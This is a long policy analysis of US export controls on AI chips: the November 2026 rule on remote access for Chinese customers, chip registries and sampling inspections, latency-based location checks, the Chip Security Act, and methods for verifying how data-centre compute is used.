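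The rule covers data centres overseas, which leaves one large exception. Carnegie notes that a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even when the buyer has a foreign parent, so a Chinese company renting chips in Texas appears to remain outside the rule. American officials can at least subpoena a host in Texas, which they cannot easily do to one in Jakarta.

American export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask who a data centre's customers are.

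Morrison Foerster explains that the computing power counted towards the 12 million TPP limit can be at one site or spread across several that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Accounts of the rule leave some doubt about whether a host's Chinese customers share one limit. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) refers to access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster refers to access for "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each from one host would exceed the limit if they are counted together, but not if they are counted separately.

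The control also covers a data centre that received its chips lawfully and later takes on Chinese customers. American rules treat a change in how an item is used within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. The owner or operator then needs the licence, whether or not it took part in the original purchase. BIS has not claimed a general power over cloud services, and Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without wholly overturning it.

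A foreign product with only a small share of American parts is normally exempt from American re-export controls, but BIS does not allow that exemption here. If a Taiwanese company builds American chips into its own server, the control still applies.

No licence is needed for computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show, but the host must meet reporting requirements. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. They also account for a large share of what companies such as ByteDance do with AI chips, so the exclusion exempts much of hosts' ordinary business from licensing.

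Data centres that already supplied Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat only matters to data centres that want more American chips, but most do, because a data centre that cannot replace its chips soon falls behind its competitors.

BIS normally drafts chip rules and consults other departments, but it announced that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to act. BIS will still decide the licence applications, and case-by-case review gives it wide discretion over how strict to be.

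### What 12 million TPP buys

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives 759 chips. That is 95 of the usual eight-chip servers.

Newer chips use up the limit faster. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is 333 chips, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets. A B300 has a TPP of roughly 60,000, which lowers the limit to about 200 chips. The B300's TPP is higher because it handles 4-bit numbers faster, which helps mainly with running models. It is about as fast as a B200 at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a customer who wants to train a model gets less training speed for the same TPP by renting B300s.

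Every case in the table exceeds the limit. The smallest, the 300 servers in Malaysia, is about three times the limit, and ByteDance's planned deployment would be more than a hundred times the limit.

A company limited to 759 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, in about five months if it lost no efficiency. DeepSeek reported that the run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same TPP. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which would take more than four and a half years on 759 chips. xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 on a cluster of around 200,000 chips, over 250 times the limit.

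Most leading developers no longer publish such numbers, but the models of 2026 surely needed more. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a host from training a leading model for a Chinese customer without a licence. It still allows a host to train a competent model like DeepSeek-V3 and to run the many smaller experiments that precede a large run. As training methods improve, 12 million TPP will be enough to train better models, so BIS would have to lower the limit over time to keep its effect.

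A customer could also spread its work over several hosts. Renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would give it 7,000 chips while keeping every host below the limit. Without fast connections between the sites, the chips would be poor at training one large model together, but they would still be quite good at running a finished model for users, generating training data or testing many small models at once. Each host would know only about its own contract, not the total.

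A French company that runs Alibaba's Qwen model on rented Nvidia chips also falls outside the control, because the rule restricts who uses the computing power but not which model they run. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the data centres that secure America's lead in chips also give Chinese models a platform to spread.

### What a data centre operator knows about its customers

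An operator always knows how many chips a customer is renting, for how long and who pays. On a large contract it learns much more, because the customer discusses cooling and networking, visits the site and perhaps sends engineers. It is hard to believe that an operator could rent out 2,300 chips for years without learning who was using them.

Ownership is harder to establish, as the Malaysian case shows. According to the Journal, the Chinese company first signed the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore. When checks there became stricter, the Malaysian host asked it to register locally, and it formed a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as parent. A host that looked only at the registration would have seen a local customer. But this host had dealt with the Singapore subsidiary, so it could hardly have claimed not to know about the Chinese ownership,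 and its request would look like wilful avoidance under the new rule.

Resellers add a layer between the host and the user. Tencent reportedly reached Datasection's chips through a third company, and Shenzhen University bought its Amazon access from an intermediary. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a host remains responsible when it knows whom the reseller is supplying. But resellers have a commercial reason to hide their customers' names, since the host might otherwise offer those customers a lower price directly. A host can demand the names in its contract, as the 2024 proposal would in effect have required American providers to do, but it still has to trust the answers or audit them.

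A customer's purpose is the hardest thing for a data centre operator to know. Many large customers rent whole machines and install their own software, so the operator cannot see what runs on them, and contracts often forbid it to look. Power use and network traffic give clues about the type of work, since a long training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy while use of a public chatbot varies with the time of day. But the operator cannot tell from this whether a model is for shopping or for signals intelligence.

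The recommender exclusion depends on this kind of knowledge. Recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, and EconoTimes notes that the exclusion applies only when the chips are used exclusively for recommenders. A customer that also trained a language model on them would need a licence. Unless the host has a technical way to determine what a customer computed, it can report only what the customer tells it.

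These limits matter less for the biggest customers. A company renting 36,000 chips has few providers to choose from, signs long contracts and is well known in the industry. The knowledge test should work well for such a company, but badly for a customer that rents 500 chips at a time through several resellers.

### Objections and replies

Data centres in neutral countries bear much of the burden. A Malaysian or Singaporean operator that never agreed to American policy on China must now investigate who owns its customers or risk losing access to chips. EconoTimes quotes Greg Poling of CSIS as saying that companies trying to serve both sides will find it "progressively harder" until they have to choose. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) says that the government has not shown how much new licensing will achieve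 beyond what better enforcement of the old rules would.

The burden is probably tolerable for large contracts. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, a customer using 759 H100s pays about $13 million a year, enough for a host to afford to look into the customer's ownership. Smaller customers matter mainly because a host may have to count their use together, so BIS has good reason to settle that question after the comment period. The rule also lets a host keep Chinese business that falls below the limit and apply for a licence to exceed it. Nobody yet knows how BIS will treat the applications. If it refuses nearly all of them, the 12 million TPP limit becomes a ceiling for Chinese customers everywhere outside the United States.

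Critics also expect the rule to push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that in the longer run all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic suppliers, which he said were improving quickly. Data centres in third countries might also buy Huawei's processors if Chinese customers are their main source of income, in which case Washington would lose both the sales and the control.

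But Lau also said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. That would not happen if domestic chips were an adequate substitute today. China's government had been promoting local chips for years before the rule, and Chinese manufacturers were already selling as many advanced chips as they could make. The rule gives them more customers but no more factories. The objection is stronger over five or ten years, because those customers' money could pay for new factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares robust enforcement with a policy of making deals with China, and predicts that the United States will end up somewhere between the two.

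Carnegie's point about visibility supports a different objection, that a Chinese company is easier to watch on a foreign cloud than with its own chips at home. This advantage has been small in practice, because providers were not reporting Chinese use to the US government, and US officials had to begin mapping it in 2026, years after it started. A licensing system that requires customer lists would produce more information than the open market did, at least from companies that apply.

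The objection with the most money at stake concerns earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" assertions about their legal status. Wiley reads American controls as not having barred such access before November 2026. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 support Wiley's reading. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that those controls did not already cover such access.

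If one Chinese customer directed and funded a host's purchase of a whole cluster, BIS could invoke the headquarters rule and argue that the customer was the real buyer and the host only housed the machines. It would struggle to make that argument about a cloud with hundreds of customers, a few of them Chinese.

The 90-day period does not establish whether existing services were lawful. A government would be unlikely to let people continue an offence for three months, but BIS had already done something similar in May 2026, when it told exporters that the headquarters rule had applied all along. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) notes that data centres which had received chips without the necessary licence could go on using them until further notice. Hosts that served Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025 therefore face a risk that they could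 not have assessed when they signed their contracts. Applying for a licence to continue may increase that risk, because the application would reveal their earlier services to BIS.

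## Checking where the chips are

An exemption removes the review before a shipment, but a government can still check afterwards that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The United States did this for computers in the late 1990s, and nuclear inspectors have done it for uranium and plutonium for decades. AI chips can also be checked remotely, because the time a chip takes to return a signal limits how far away it can be.

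### Visits to high-performance computers

In 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for exports of powerful computers. Exports to Tier 1, mostly close allies, needed no licence. Tier 3 included China, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and there the licence requirement depended on the computer's speed and on whether the buyer was military or civilian. Exporters judged for themselves which kind of buyer they had. In early 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister disclosed that nuclear weapons laboratories had bought American computers, and no licensing officer had reviewed the sales.

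Congress responded in the defence act for 1998 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department at least ten days before shipping a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a Tier 3 country. If any of the reviewing agencies objected, the exporter needed a licence. After the shipment, Commerce officials had to visit the buyer to verify that each computer was installed there and check how it was being used.

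According to BXA, renamed BIS in 2002, its enforcement arm had 162 staff in the year to September 2000, 104 of them special agents. That year, agents and embassy staff made 684 visits after shipment, covering all kinds of controlled goods. They found something that needed further action on 45 visits, or 6.6%. Because the visits were not a random sample, this figure is not a diversion rate. Officials also made 281 checks before deciding on licences, which led enforcement staff to recommend turning back 32 applications. China admitted American inspectors under a special arrangement, and they made their hundredth visit there in September 2000.

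The visits could establish less than Congress had asked for. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), Harold Johnson of GAO said that they helped detect and deter physical diversion but did not verify how a buyer used a computer. Energy Department officials had told GAO that a user could easily hide the actual use. Inspectors could discover it from the machine's internal records, but this required sophisticated, expensive and intrusive analysis.

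The system faded mainly because the government kept raising the computer speed above which it applied. Between 1993 and May 2000 it relaxed the computer controls four times, each time arguing that slower machines had become too widely available to control. GAO could not assess the argument, because officials had not defined "widely available", and they had based new limits on manufacturers' forecasts of their next processors rather than on actual sales. Johnson added that the computers were available partly because the United States did not generally control their components. A civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country could import processors and assemble a machine that would have needed a licence if imported whole. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the figure in the 1998 law, and few exports were still fast enough to require a visit.

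AI chips are easier to control than those computers were. A few companies design them, TSMC makes most of them, and a buyer cannot assemble an H100 from uncontrolled parts. But today's best chip will be ordinary in a few years, and a regime that tracks every chip it has ever covered will spend more and more of its effort on old ones.

In 1990, a National Academies panel visited London for its 1991 study and discussed with British officials whether COCOM could relax controls on Eastern Europe if buyers there accepted verification. The officials said checks would work only if they continued for the whole life of the equipment, which would not be cost-effective and which nobody could afford. They also expected any such scheme to extend the reach of American law, which Britain already found unacceptable. The United States went ahead anyway and set up teams that year to visit buyers in Central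 Europe.

The lifetime objection is weaker for AI chips, because a data centre typically uses a chip for about five years, while a machine tool may run for thirty. But there are many more items to check, since a single data centre may hold more chips than there were supercomputers in the world in 1990.

### End-use checks today

BIS made about 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, counting visits before and after shipment. That was a little over 50% more than the comparable total of 965 in 2000. Over that period, BIS took on the controls on AI chips and a near-total embargo on technology for Russia.

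BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024. It posts about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2023 the think tank CNAS found that one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave BIS $191 million for 2024 and about $235 million for 2026. The 2026 budget pays for all of the bureau's licensing and enforcement worldwide, and it is less than half the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of the Super Micro case.

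American officials also need the host government's permission to visit. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted exports to a company if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and after another 60 days it can put the company on the Entity List. This gives companies a reason to lobby their government to allow checks. The rule works less well where buyers need no licence, because officials cannot use licence applications to find out whom to visit. Shipping data identify the first recipient, but a server may change hands several times before an inspector arrives.

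### Keeping accounts of chips

When nuclear inspectors compare a plant's accounts with its actual stock, they use two lines of arithmetic:

*book stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments*

*amount unaccounted for = book stock − physical count*

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500. Its book stock is 11,500. If inspectors count 11,380, 120 chips are unaccounted for. At a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid, the difference is almost never zero, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement error would explain. Chips can be counted individually, so any gap needs an explanation.

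The same method would need a chip registry, a list of every controlled chip with its serial number, holder and site. Both parties would report each transfer, so a shipment with no matching receipt would be noticeable within days. Import certificates gave COCOM governments similar information about the first importer only, whereas a registry would also cover later owners. The whole registry could be checked against the manufacturer's production records, because holders' stocks plus scrapped chips should add up to the number made.

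A registry started today would have no record of the millions of chips that Nvidia and its competitors have already sold, many of them through server makers and resellers. Each holder would first have to declare what it has. Comparing the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records would give the first direct estimate of how many chips are missing, although the estimate would be too high if honest owners failed to register.

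Resales and acquisitions would complicate the registry. When an owner resells chips, the registry stays complete only if the buyer is registered too. Governments would therefore have to forbid sales to unregistered buyers, and small buyers would have to register even to buy a few second-hand servers. If an investor buys the company that owns the chips, none of the entries change, so the registry would also need to record each holder's parent company.

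Repairs constantly move chips in and out of data centres. A customer usually returns a failed chip and gets a replacement with a different serial number, so for some weeks both chips are in transit. If 5% of a fleet of 100,000 fail in a year, 5,000 chips leave their data centres for repair. A thief could hide 1,000 working chips among them unless the repairer confirmed that each one had arrived. Some repairs also take place outside any manufacturer's system. By mid-2025, small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and one firm was repairing up to 500 a month.

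Falsely reporting a chip as scrapped is the easiest way to falsify the accounts, because the holder can sell the chip and an inspector has nothing left to count. Under IAEA rules, nuclear material can be removed from the accounts only when nobody can practicably recover it. The equivalent for chips would be to return the processor to its maker or destroy it in front of a witness. Photographs of crushed circuit boards would prove little, because the processor is the valuable part and a repair shop can move it to a new board.

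### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip, but a random sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose that a registry lists *N* chips, of which *d* are missing, and that inspectors pick *n* entries at random. Each missing chip escapes the sample with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*) raised to the power *d*. To find at least one with probability *P*, inspectors therefore need to check about

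*n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))*

The table shows the result for a registry of 100,000 chips and a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The last column assumes that every missing chip has been replaced with a dummy and that inspectors recognise a dummy one time in ten.

| Missing chips | Checks needed | Checks needed if inspectors miss nine dummies in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
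| 100 | About 3,000 | About 30,000 |
| 50 | About 5,800 | About 58,000 |
| 10 | About 26,000 | Impossible: checking all 100,000 gives a 65% chance |

The number of checks inspectors need depends mainly on the proportion of chips missing. If 1% are gone, inspectors need about 300 checks whether the registry lists 50,000 chips or 500,000. Sampling can therefore detect large-scale diversion with few checks, though it is poor at finding a few stolen servers. Missing a few servers matters less, since a country needs thousands of chips to train a leading model.

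The formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be sampled, and inspectors trying to save on travel can easily break that assumption. If a country has 200 data centres and all the missing chips are registered to one of them, inspectors who choose sites at random would have to visit 190 to have a 95% chance of reaching it. They do much better to draw serial numbers from the whole registry and visit the sites where those chips are registered, because they are then more likely to visit the sites with the most registered chips.

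The last column of the table is probably optimistic. It treats each dummy as a separate chance to notice something, but an inspector fooled by one good copy will probably accept the rest. The Department of Justice alleges that the Super Micro conspirators moved serial-number labels onto their dummies, so a count of labels would have matched the records. Inspectors need proof of a chip's identity that can't be moved to a dummy, which would bring the 3,000 checks back down to 300.

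Audits also work better with little warning. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the American bill on chip tracking provides for "periodic" audits when it should require random or short-notice ones. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips from another site or, as in the Super Micro warehouse, spend the previous day preparing. Short notice is harder to arrange abroad than at home, though, because the host government must agree to the visit and sometimes wants to take part.

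### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification could confirm where most chips are without a site visit. GPS works poorly for this because its signals barely penetrate a data centre and anyone can imitate them. Internet addresses are easy to disguise. The more promising method times a chip's replies to a server at a known location, since the speed of light limits how far away the chip can be.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 500 km away by fibre. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make light in the cable go faster. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light through fibre, so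 a cautious verifier would allow for 750 km.

If a landmark in Singapore got a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip could not be in China, since even Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away and a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A landmark in Taipei would need a limit below 2.5 milliseconds, because a chip in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, about 250 km away, could reply in that time. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that supports mandatory location checks, estimates that they are accurate to about 50 miles. Guaranteeing that by timing alone would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. Cables rarely run straight and every switch adds delay, so this would require landmarks close to most of the world's large data centres.

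Timing alone does not show which machine replied. An owner could ship a chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply in its place, so the chip needs a secret key that nobody can read out. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the landmark checks the signature against a public record of the chip's identity. Because the number is random, the owner cannot prepare the signature in advance. The computer in Malaysia could forward the number to the chip in China and pass back the signature, but the detour would add more than 20 milliseconds, which the landmark would detect. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips already contain such keys, which customers use to confirm that they are running on genuine hardware.

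Extracting a chip's key would defeat this check. Anyone with a copy could put it in a computer next to the landmark, and the check would then place the chip there, wherever it really was. In October 2025 American researchers extracted comparable keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 17,000 chips would have to extract 17,000 keys. A flaw in the chips' shared software would be far worse, because it might expose every key at once.

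Chips that do not respond are a more common problem. A smuggled chip can work in a Chinese data centre without connecting to any landmark. Location verification therefore confirms the position of chips whose owners cooperate and leaves a list of the rest. If 98% of 100,000 chips respond each week, inspectors have 2,000 left to ask about. Some will be broken, in storage or on a secure network, and their owners can explain those. The method works only if a failure to respond has consequences, such as a visit or a halt to further sales.

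### Tests and Nvidia's own software

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports that developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia H100s. Google reportedly uses similar systems to track its own chips, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*. In both cases, the chip's owner wanted the test to succeed. These cases show that the timing works, but they provide much less evidence about how it would hold up against an owner trying to evade it in order to sell $300,000 servers.

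In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, tracking software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. The company confirmed that the software could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia made the software compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States on 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony. The software is free. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

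EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays. That is under a sixth of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), the new requirement makes neoclouds prove where their chips are, which puts the burden on the company that benefits from the sale.

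The requirement works on customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia and have a reputation to protect. It does less to stop a front company that buys through a server maker, never runs the servers and expects to disappear. Nvidia would also be judging its own customers, and until December 2026 it did not accept that smuggling was happening. The software would be much more useful to export control officials if the government could see the results, or at least the list of chips that fail to report.

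### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering compulsory tracking since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported at the time that the bill would have required chipmakers to add location verification to their hardware. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, exporters would have had 180 days to comply and would have had to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, wanted to go further, telling Reuters in 2025 that unlicensed chips should be unable to start up.

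Later versions were milder. An amendment that reached the House Rules Committee (2025) in August gave the government a year and required only technology that was already feasible when the law took effect. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 was broad. As quoted by Rehman, it requires each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has diverted it, "to the maximum extent practicable". Software, hardware and periodic on-site audits all count, and the Commerce Department can choose which to require. The department could therefore comply by using audits instead of location verification.

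In July 2026 the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Defence bills nearly always pass, but Congress was still negotiating the text in mid-November, and the Act was not yet law in early December. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

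The Act covers exports to any foreign country, so a data centre in Osaka would have to meet the same requirement as one in Kuala Lumpur. Trusted partners would still receive chips without waiting for a licence, but they would face checks that an exemption based on trust does not require.

Rewarding people who report illegal exports would help find the chips that tracking misses. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, under which BIS would offer such rewards, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Dozens of people must have packed, labelled and moved the servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme, and a reward would give each of them a reason to call BIS.

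### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main lobby group for American chipmakers, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Foster said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Its decision later that month to require location software from its own customers makes the infeasibility claim hard to sustain, at least for country-level checks on willing customers.

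Security is a more serious worry. Any function that lets an outsider query a chip might also let an intruder in, and foreign customers might suspect Washington of planning to switch their chips off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any and publicly opposed building kill switches into chips.

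The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill may not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. It adds that the owner would control the software, which would use existing channels for managing fleets of chips. This is a good answer for the timing method, because a function that only signs a random number gives an attacker little to exploit, but a weaker one for management software that also reports temperature, workload and configuration. The registry would be a target too, because a hostile government could use it to find where its rivals keep their computing power.

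Without a kill switch, a chip keeps working in China whether or not it reports its location. It is worth just as much to the buyer, so tracking cannot reduce its resale price and can only raise the chance that officials identify the seller. Foster's proposal would make a stolen chip almost worthless, but it would also give the United States the power that foreign customers fear.

Chipmakers' groups also fear lost sales. Companies that track sensitive shipments argue the opposite in a letter described in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, an NBC News report of June 2026. The letter had six signatories, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, and they would presumably gain business from the law. Their argument still has some force. As the Center for AI Safety puts it, without location checks BIS must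 choose between broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips and looser rules that let more chips leak.

The November 2026 rule has made this choice concrete, because Malaysian and Indonesian companies now need licences that they did not need a month earlier. If BIS let a company skip the licence once its chips reported their location, tracking would increase sales there. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version of the bill, listed this among its aims and predicted "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. That prediction does not bind BIS, so a customer in Jakarta would have reason to wait for the exemption before welcoming tracking.

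### What partners would accept

Europeans still resented American re-export controls in 1990, when French industrialists told the National Academies panel that the United States did not seem to trust their country's export controls. A demand to inspect chips in Paris or Tokyo would suggest a similar distrust, since an exemption is supposed to recognise that the partner does its own checking.

Some checks are more unwelcome than others. A licence delays every order, and a visit by foreign officials disrupts a data centre and embarrasses the host government. A timed signal barely burdens the operator, but it discloses information to whoever runs the landmark. Partners would probably mind much less if they ran the landmarks and the registry themselves. Canada's register of approved recipients is a precedent for a partner keeping the list, and the IAEA's sampling of Euratom's work is a precedent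 for an outsider checking it. A partner could apply the same formula to its own chips, and American inspectors could repeat part of the sample. For a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 1% of the chips, the partner's inspectors would examine about 300, which would take a small team a few weeks.

A chip registry would also work better if it included chips in the United States. There is a precedent from the 1960s, when Germany and Japan complained that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, although the treaty would not require it. American cloud companies would dislike being included in the registry, but it would remove the objection that only foreigners have to prove their honesty. It would also close a gap, because smugglers can buy chips inside the country, as the Tampa defendants allegedly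 did through their American company.

Some chips would have to stay outside any shared system. A partner's defence ministry or intelligence service will not let its computers answer signals from abroad, and the United States would refuse the same request. Partners could declare the number of such chips and have their own auditors certify it. This would work only if the number stayed small, because the accounts would be of little use if a government claimed that half its chips were secret.

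A partner that refused all checks could still apply for licences, so verification would be a condition of the exemption, and the partner could weigh one against the other. Japan and Germany, whose companies buy many chips and cannot easily wait months for each order, might well accept automatic reports from a registry that they controlled. It is harder to persuade governments to accept this condition when they already have the exemption without it. As of December 2026, BIS has not asked Japan, South Korea or any European ally to give up anything in return for their exemptions.

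## Checking how compute is used and who holds model weights

A chip that correctly reports that it is in Osaka can still be used by a customer in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that Chinese developers still trained their leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they accessed through offshore partners.

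The November 2026 rule makes hosts responsible for how much computing power they give Chinese customers and, under the exclusion for recommender systems, for what those customers compute. A location check doesn't show how much computing power customers receive, what they compute, or who holds the weights that training produces. A regime that exempted partners from licensing would therefore need evidence of how the chips are used and who holds the weights.

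Most research on verifying how compute is used concerns treaties between rival powers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task into checking that an operator's declared work is what the operator says it is, and checking that the operator is not doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The aim was to find methods that would work even against a state determined to hide violations. Verification is easier for exempted partners, because the party with a reason to lie is usually a company and the host government may help the inspectors. A method too weak for a treaty with China could therefore still be useful in Malaysia or Japan.

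### Workload records and re-running

The simplest evidence of use is a log of every job, listing the customer, the program, the number of chips and the hours. A dishonest host can write a false log, so researchers have looked for ways to make a record during the job that the host can't change later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts a device on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world. It builds on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in 2025.

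A device computes a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the host has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation and checks the result. An optical splitter lets the host see everything sent to the inspector, so neither side has to trust a processor the other built.

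Random checks are as efficient here as they are for counting chips. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a host that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is. The storage is also manageable. A streamed answer wraps each token (a word or piece of a word) in about 200 bytes of formatting, so a site that produces 50 billion tokens a day would have to keep about 10 terabytes of records daily.

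The design covers only data that leaves by cable. A host could train an undeclared model and send the weights out on a disk, much as Chinese engineers carried training data into Malaysia in suitcases, so inspectors would also have to watch the building. The device does not exist yet, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

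Re-running a model is hard to use as a check because two honest runs can differ slightly. Chips round numbers, and the result depends on the order in which they add them. The inspector must allow for some difference, and a cheater can hide deviations within that allowance. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured the honest variation and tested a detector on models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, but the largest open Chinese models of 2026 have more than 2 trillion. For training, an inspector could re-run short stretches between saved copies of the model, but Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of catching code and data designed to fool such partial checks.

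Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work happened. To find undeclared work, inspectors could compare the electricity the chips used with what the declared work should need. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading alone cannot rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. They also found a schedule that matched the declared energy use while hiding computation equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

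The result improved greatly when the inspector could re-run the declared work under the operating conditions observed in the data centre. In the most restricted case, the fraction of computing work that could be hidden fell to 0.059. If that figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the work of 5,900 chips, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about 20 days. At a site with 5,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of about 300. Combining re-runs with these observations is therefore much more useful for checking a medium-sized cloud company than for checking the largest campuses.

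*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) extends the measurements to a newer chip, the H200, and uses recordings of training hidden inside what was declared as serving a finished model. These recordings were still made in a laboratory, on hardware whose owner wanted the measurement to work.

### Signed statements from the chip

A chip can also use the secret key that would serve for location verification to sign a statement of which firmware and settings it is running, a process called attestation. To prove how the chip is used, the statement would also have to identify the customer's program. A host could then show, for example, that a Chinese customer's chips had loaded only an approved recommender system.

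*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks of this kind are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". Confidential computing keeps a customer's data encrypted so that the host cannot read it. The paper describes Nvidia's version as the most relevant existing technology because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. The H100 version did not cover work spread over many chips, and leading training runs use thousands. Nvidia advertises its later Blackwell chips as protecting the links between chips too, which removes part of the obstacle.

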